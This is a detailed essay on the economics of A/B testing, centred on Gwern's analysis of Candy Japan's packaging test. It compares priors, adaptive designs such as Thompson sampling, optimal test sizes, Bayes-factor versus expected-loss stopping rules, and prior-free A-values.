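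The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) find that a few large, high-powered tests are best when most gains come from typical ideas, but many small tests are better when most gains come from rare, very large successes. Beta priors like Gwern's make very large effects extremely improbable. That seems right for a cardboard box with the same sweets inside, but would be a poor assumption for a change to the price or the sweets themselves.

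The value of more testing also depends on the profit from keeping a customer for an extra month. The calculations with corrected inputs use the average of $6.67, which is probably too low. If the true figure was $10, the printed box would need a smaller reduction in cancellations to pay for itself, and each customer it kept would be worth more. With that figure and Beta(142, 223), the company should still have chosen the plain box on the existing data, but testing another 1,000 customers per group would be worth about $8,000, four times the cost of the boxes. The owner could have estimated the monthly profit per customer from his own accounts before paying for another test.

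## Adaptive tests and later methods

All the tests valued so far have a fixed size, so the company pays for every printed box in the plan even if early results make the box look hopeless. An adaptive test lets the company stop early or change the share of customers who get each box as results arrive. *Candy Japan's new box A/B test* suggests that this could make testing profitable where a fixed test is not.

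Stopping a test early could save a lot of money. On Gwern's inputs, a fixed test of 5,000 more customers per group was worth about $250, but its boxes cost $1,650. Most of that money would be spent confirming that the printed box isn't profitable. If the company could stop early in those cases and still get the full $250 of value, the test would pay for itself as long as it used fewer than about 760 printed boxes on average.

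### Working backwards through a tree

Gwern first treats the test as a game against nature. The company chooses a box for each customer, who then cancels or stays. All the possible sequences of choices and outcomes form a tree, and the company can find the best plan by starting at the end:

1. At the end of each path, calculate the expected profit from using the better-looking box from then on, given the cancellations along that path.
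2. Go back to the last customer. The value of sending a particular box is the average over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities at that point, including the money gained or lost on that customer.
3. The company can pick the box, so the value of reaching that point is the larger of the two averages.
4. Repeat for the customer before, until reaching the first one.

Gwern works through an example with four customers and a flat prior. The first customer gets the plain box, which is cheaper. If that customer stays, the plan is to keep sending plain boxes. If the customer cancels, the next one gets a printed box, and if that customer cancels too, the plan is to return to the plain box.

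The code for this plan mixes two priors. It uses the flat prior to predict what each customer will do and the narrow Beta(900, 1407) to choose a box at the end. Four customers are too few to overturn the narrow prior, so every path ends with the plain box. The plan maximizes earnings from those four customers and ignores what their responses show about later ones.

The tree also grows fourfold with each customer. Ten customers already give more than a million endpoints, and Gwern's computer had only enough memory for nine. Neil Shepperd wrote a much more efficient program. Because the order of events doesn't matter, it tracks only how many customers got each box and how many of them cancelled, and stores each combination once. It handled 242 customers before running out of memory.

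With the narrow prior, always using the plain box is worth $631,869, and the best adaptive plan is worth exactly the same because it never uses a printed box. Even if all 242 customers received a printed box, it would look profitable only if 36 or fewer cancelled, and the prior predicts about 94 cancellations. Gwern thought a plan might have to cover 10,000 customers before printed boxes were worth trying, which is far too many for an exact calculation.

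With a nearly flat prior, Beta(1.1, 1.1), the same program values the plain box at $2,960,718 and the adaptive plan at $5,275,332. This gain comes mostly from the prior rather than the packaging. The prior allows cancellation rates close to zero, which would make customers extremely valuable, and the adaptive plan gains by searching for a box with such a rate. The average stay under this prior is 12 months, compared with 2.6 under the narrow prior. If 242 customers in a row stayed with one box, the program's estimate of the average stay for future customers would be about 200 years.

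### Thompson sampling

Gwern's more practical proposal is to keep testing indefinitely with Thompson sampling. Each new customer gets the printed box with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the more profitable option, after subtracting the cost of the box. If that chance is 7%, 7% of new customers get one. The share rises if the results are good and shrinks towards zero if they are bad.

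*I heard you like A/B testing*, an undated blog post by someone at Candy Japan, describes a similar idea about testing web pages. Paying for each visitor made the writer question the usual method of splitting visitors evenly until a set date. The post compares the problem to owning two racehorses and choosing which one to enter in each race.

Cancellations take time to appear, which is a problem for any adaptive method. Thompson sampling works fairly well despite the delay because it keeps assigning some customers to each box while the company waits for results. Gwern simulated one customer a day, with each result known 31 days later, and ran each of four scenarios once for 20,000 customers.

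| True effect of the printed box | Printed boxes sent | Extra cost of boxes | Final probability that the box pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises cancellations by 5 points | 172 | $57 | 0.5% |
| No effect | 283 | $93 | 1.7% |
| Lowers cancellations by 0.2 points | 274 | $90 | 0.6% |
| Lowers cancellations by 5 points | 10,764 | $3,552 | over 99.99% |

Gwern observes that the sampler gave the right result every time, at a modest cost when the box was unprofitable. He concludes that Thompson sampling could make this kind of experiment cost-effective.

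The runs do show that adaptive sampling is cheap, although the table leaves out some of the cost. In the first scenario, the printed boxes would also drive away about nine extra customers, worth roughly $125 at Gwern's lifetime value of $14.59 each. But in three of the four runs the narrow prior already gave the right answer, and the sampling added little information about the printed box. In the no-effect run, the 1.7% probability is what one would get if the 283 customers with printed boxes had cancelled at exactly the rate the prior predicted. The probability fell mainly because nearly 20,000 other customers gave a precise estimate of the plain box's cancellation rate.

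The fourth run is impressive but very unlikely. Under Gwern's prior, the difference between the boxes has a standard deviation of about 1.44 points, so a reduction of 5 points or more has a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The printed boxes that pay for themselves lower cancellations by 2.8 points on average, only slightly more than the 2.15 needed to break even. Distinguishing such a box from an unprofitable one takes roughly 20 times as much data as it would if the reduction were 5 points.

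The sampler is also slow. In the fourth run, the probability that the box pays had passed 50% by the 10,000th customer. At Gwern's 344 new customers a month, 10,000 customers take about two and a half years, and the full run of 20,000 takes nearly five. At a more realistic 80 a month, the full run would take 21 years.

Whether Thompson sampling is profitable depends on its average result, weighted by the probability of each scenario, which Gwern did not calculate. Before the company's test, even learning the truth immediately was worth only about $780 on his inputs, and Thompson sampling, which learns slowly, would capture only part of that. The wider prior he described, Beta(142, 223), is much more favorable to Thompson sampling because it puts the probability of a reduction of at least 5 points at about 8%. The case for adaptive testing therefore depends on the same disputed prior as the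 case for a fixed test.

### A test that changed a decision

In 2017 Gwern faced a decision about his own website that he compared to Candy Japan's. A Google banner ad earned him about $360 a year, and *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) reports a test of whether it drove away too many readers to justify that income. He valued a page view at 2 cents by asking himself how much traffic he would give up for the money. With 635,123 page views a year, the ad would not be worth keeping if it reduced total traffic by more than about 2.8%. Around 60% of visitors blocked ads, so the equivalent reduction among those who saw them was about 7%.

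Gwern switched the ad on and off at random in two-day blocks. Randomizing by reader would have missed part of the harm, because a reader who dislikes the ad may not share the page with others. Each day without the ad cost him about a dollar, so the test cost roughly $160 over 288 days. He later noticed that his script used the date on each reader's device, so people in other time zones saw ads on days meant to be ad-free. He corrected for this by using the measured share of each day's page views that had an ad.

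Gwern estimated that traffic would fall by about 14% if every reader saw the ad, twice the 7% he could accept. With 40% of readers seeing it, the loss would be nearly 6% of total traffic. He removed the ad. Keeping it would have had a net present value of about −$7,700 by his formula.

The true traffic loss could be well outside his 95% interval of 13% to 16%. He shuffled the ad exposure among the days at random and reran the model, and in a quarter of the shuffles it estimated a loss of more than 6%. The model does not allow ads to increase traffic, so it tends to estimate a loss from noise alone. Only about 1.4% of the shuffles gave a loss as large as the one estimated from the real data, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. He also reports a 9.7% loss during the test, but that figure is an average of daily percentages. His totals of 15,458 lost page views and 380,140 actual ones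 give a loss of 4.1%. A second test with a simpler ad ran into large surges of traffic, and he has not published its full analysis.

This test was much more worthwhile than Candy Japan's because it cost little and its result could plausibly fall on either side of the break-even point. But Gwern's statistical models were too slow for him to calculate how long it should run, so he guessed that about ten months would be enough.

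### Choosing the size that earns most

Feit and Berman's *Test & Roll* (2019) gives a simple way to choose the size of a test. A company has N customers in total. It tests each version on n of them, then gives the remaining N − 2n whichever version did better, however small the lead. A larger test picks the better version more often but leaves fewer customers to benefit. If both versions have the same prior and cost the same, the expected gain over choosing without a test is proportional to

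(N − 2n) × √(n / (n + k)).

For cancellation rates, k is the number of imaginary customers in the prior for each version. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

n = √(kN/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4.

Suppose the printed box had cost the same as the plain one. Gwern's prior has k = 2,307, and ten years at 344 new customers a month gives N = 41,280. With these values, the formula gives a best test size of about 3,450 customers per group. A test of that size would prevent about 150 cancellations over the ten years, compared with picking a box without testing. With 80 new customers a month, the best size falls to about 1,190 per group.

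So even Gwern's narrow prior can justify a test several times larger than the company's if the boxes cost the same. With that prior, a fixed test is such poor value because one box costs 33 cents more.

A company with several ideas to test must also choose among them. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) aims to maximize the total expected return from all the changes a company adopts. It can also account for an owner's dislike of risk by counting a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

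### The problem of false positives

Methods that maximize profit can adopt a change on weak evidence. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, criticize one popular example, expected-loss stopping. Chris Stucchio described this rule in a 2015 paper for the testing company VWO. The rule keeps calculating how much the company would lose on average by choosing the version that is currently ahead. Once this falls below a small tolerance, the test stops and the company adopts that version.

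If the two versions are equally good, choosing either one loses nothing, so the expected loss falls below the tolerance as data accumulate, even without evidence that the new version is better. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation, the rule adopted a new version that was no better than the old one 49.9% of the time.

They compare it with stopping on the Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the change has an effect divided by their probability if it has none. If the change has no effect, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a company that waits for 20 can check after every customer without raising its false positive rate above 5%. In the simulation, the rate was below 2%. But detecting a real effect took about 500 customers per group on average, compared with 85 for expected-loss stopping.

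A false positive is harmless if adopting a useless change costs nothing. To test this, Schultzberg and Frånberg measured regret, the amount by which a decision falls short of the best one, and added a cost for every change adopted. Expected-loss stopping had the lowest regret when that cost was zero, but a Bayes factor rule had lower regret once the cost reached about 2% of the size of a typical real effect.

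Candy Japan is far past that point. Under Gwern's prior, the average difference between the boxes is about 1.1 points in either direction. The printed box must reduce cancellations by about 3.1 points to cover its cost, which is nearly three times that difference, so choosing whichever box had fewer cancellations would have been a bad rule.

Gwern's method avoids this mistake because it counts the cost of the boxes. But it sets no fixed limit on false positives, and their rate depends on the prior. With his narrow prior and the company's 440 customers per group, he would adopt the printed box only if it cut the observed cancellation rate by more than 13 percentage points, which a useless box would do in about one in 40,000 tests. With a flat prior and the corrected costs, he would adopt a useless box in a little under one in five tests.

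The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that for many cost functions the most profitable rule is a Bayes factor threshold, or close to one, so a company that states its costs also chooses its error rates. They add that a prior fitted to a company's past tests can limit the share of adopted changes that are useless. That takes about 200 past experiments, far more than a small sweets company is likely to have.

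### Pricing more data without a prior

A decision-maker with no past tests to learn from can instead do without a prior. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) agree that costs should determine how much evidence is enough, but their method does not require stated beliefs about the effect. Their decision-maker has an estimate and its standard error, and can adopt the change, reject it or pay for another study. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the average loss under whichever true effect makes that loss largest.

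The expected loss from a wrong decision is greatest when the effect is moderate. A mistake about a very large effect would be expensive, but the data would almost always prevent it. Mistakes about a tiny effect are common and cost little. The best rule is to decide immediately if the estimate is far enough from break-even, measured in standard errors, and otherwise to collect more data. If a new study costs more, an estimate closer to break-even is enough to justify an immediate decision.

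Their A-value is the price at which another study stops being worthwhile. It is higher when the estimate is close to break-even and when the standard error is large in money terms. By the same calculation, the usual 5% significance threshold, which requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from break-even, is right only if an equally precise new study costs about 0.15% of one standard error in money terms. For Candy Japan, with corrected inputs, one standard error is worth about $72,000, so the usual threshold would suit a repeat test costing about $110, but the printed boxes alone would cost about $900.

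Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the method to 42 studies of programmes that give cash to poor households. They assume that each programme would expand to 10,000 households at $1,000 each, and that another study would be as precise as the existing one. The median A-value is about $3,500. The mean is much higher, about $310,000, because a few very imprecise studies have very large values. If another study cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three of the programmes.

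A study in Nepal shows how much the ranking depends on rejecting a prior. Its estimate is close to zero with a very large standard error, yet its A-value of $6.8 million is the highest of all. When the authors also tried a prior fitted to all 42 studies, the Nepal programme ranked near the bottom, because another study that noisy would almost never change the recommendation.

In simulations based on the 42 programmes, choosing follow-up studies by A-value generally gave better results than using the fitted prior. But the simulations treat every study's estimate, even the noisiest, as the true effect. This makes extreme effects more common than they probably are in reality, which puts the fitted prior at a disadvantage.

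Candy Japan presents the same conflict. With corrected inputs, the observed reduction of 1.3 points is 0.54 standard errors short of break-even. Comparing this with the cash-transfer results gives an A-value of roughly $3,800, or about $6,000 on Gwern's original inputs. Both are well above the $900 cost of the boxes, so by this method the test is worth repeating. The repeat is worth less than a dollar with Gwern's narrow prior and about $660 with Beta(142, 223), which is still less than the boxes cost.

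The A-value is so much higher because it covers effects larger than Gwern thought plausible for any packaging. For a decision based on one study, the worst case is about three quarters of a standard error from break-even, which here could be a box that cuts cancellations by about 5.6 points. The A-value also leaves out what the company loses while it waits for the result, which matters more to a small shop that may close than to a long-running aid programme.

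Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that their rule, which doesn't ask for a prior, is also the best one for someone whose prior is symmetric around break-even, so it is not neutral. For Candy Japan, such a prior would give the printed box an even chance of paying for itself, while Gwern's prior gives it a 7% chance. They also offer a version that blends the worst case with a stated prior, but that prior must be centred on break-even too, and Gwern's is centred on the box making no difference.
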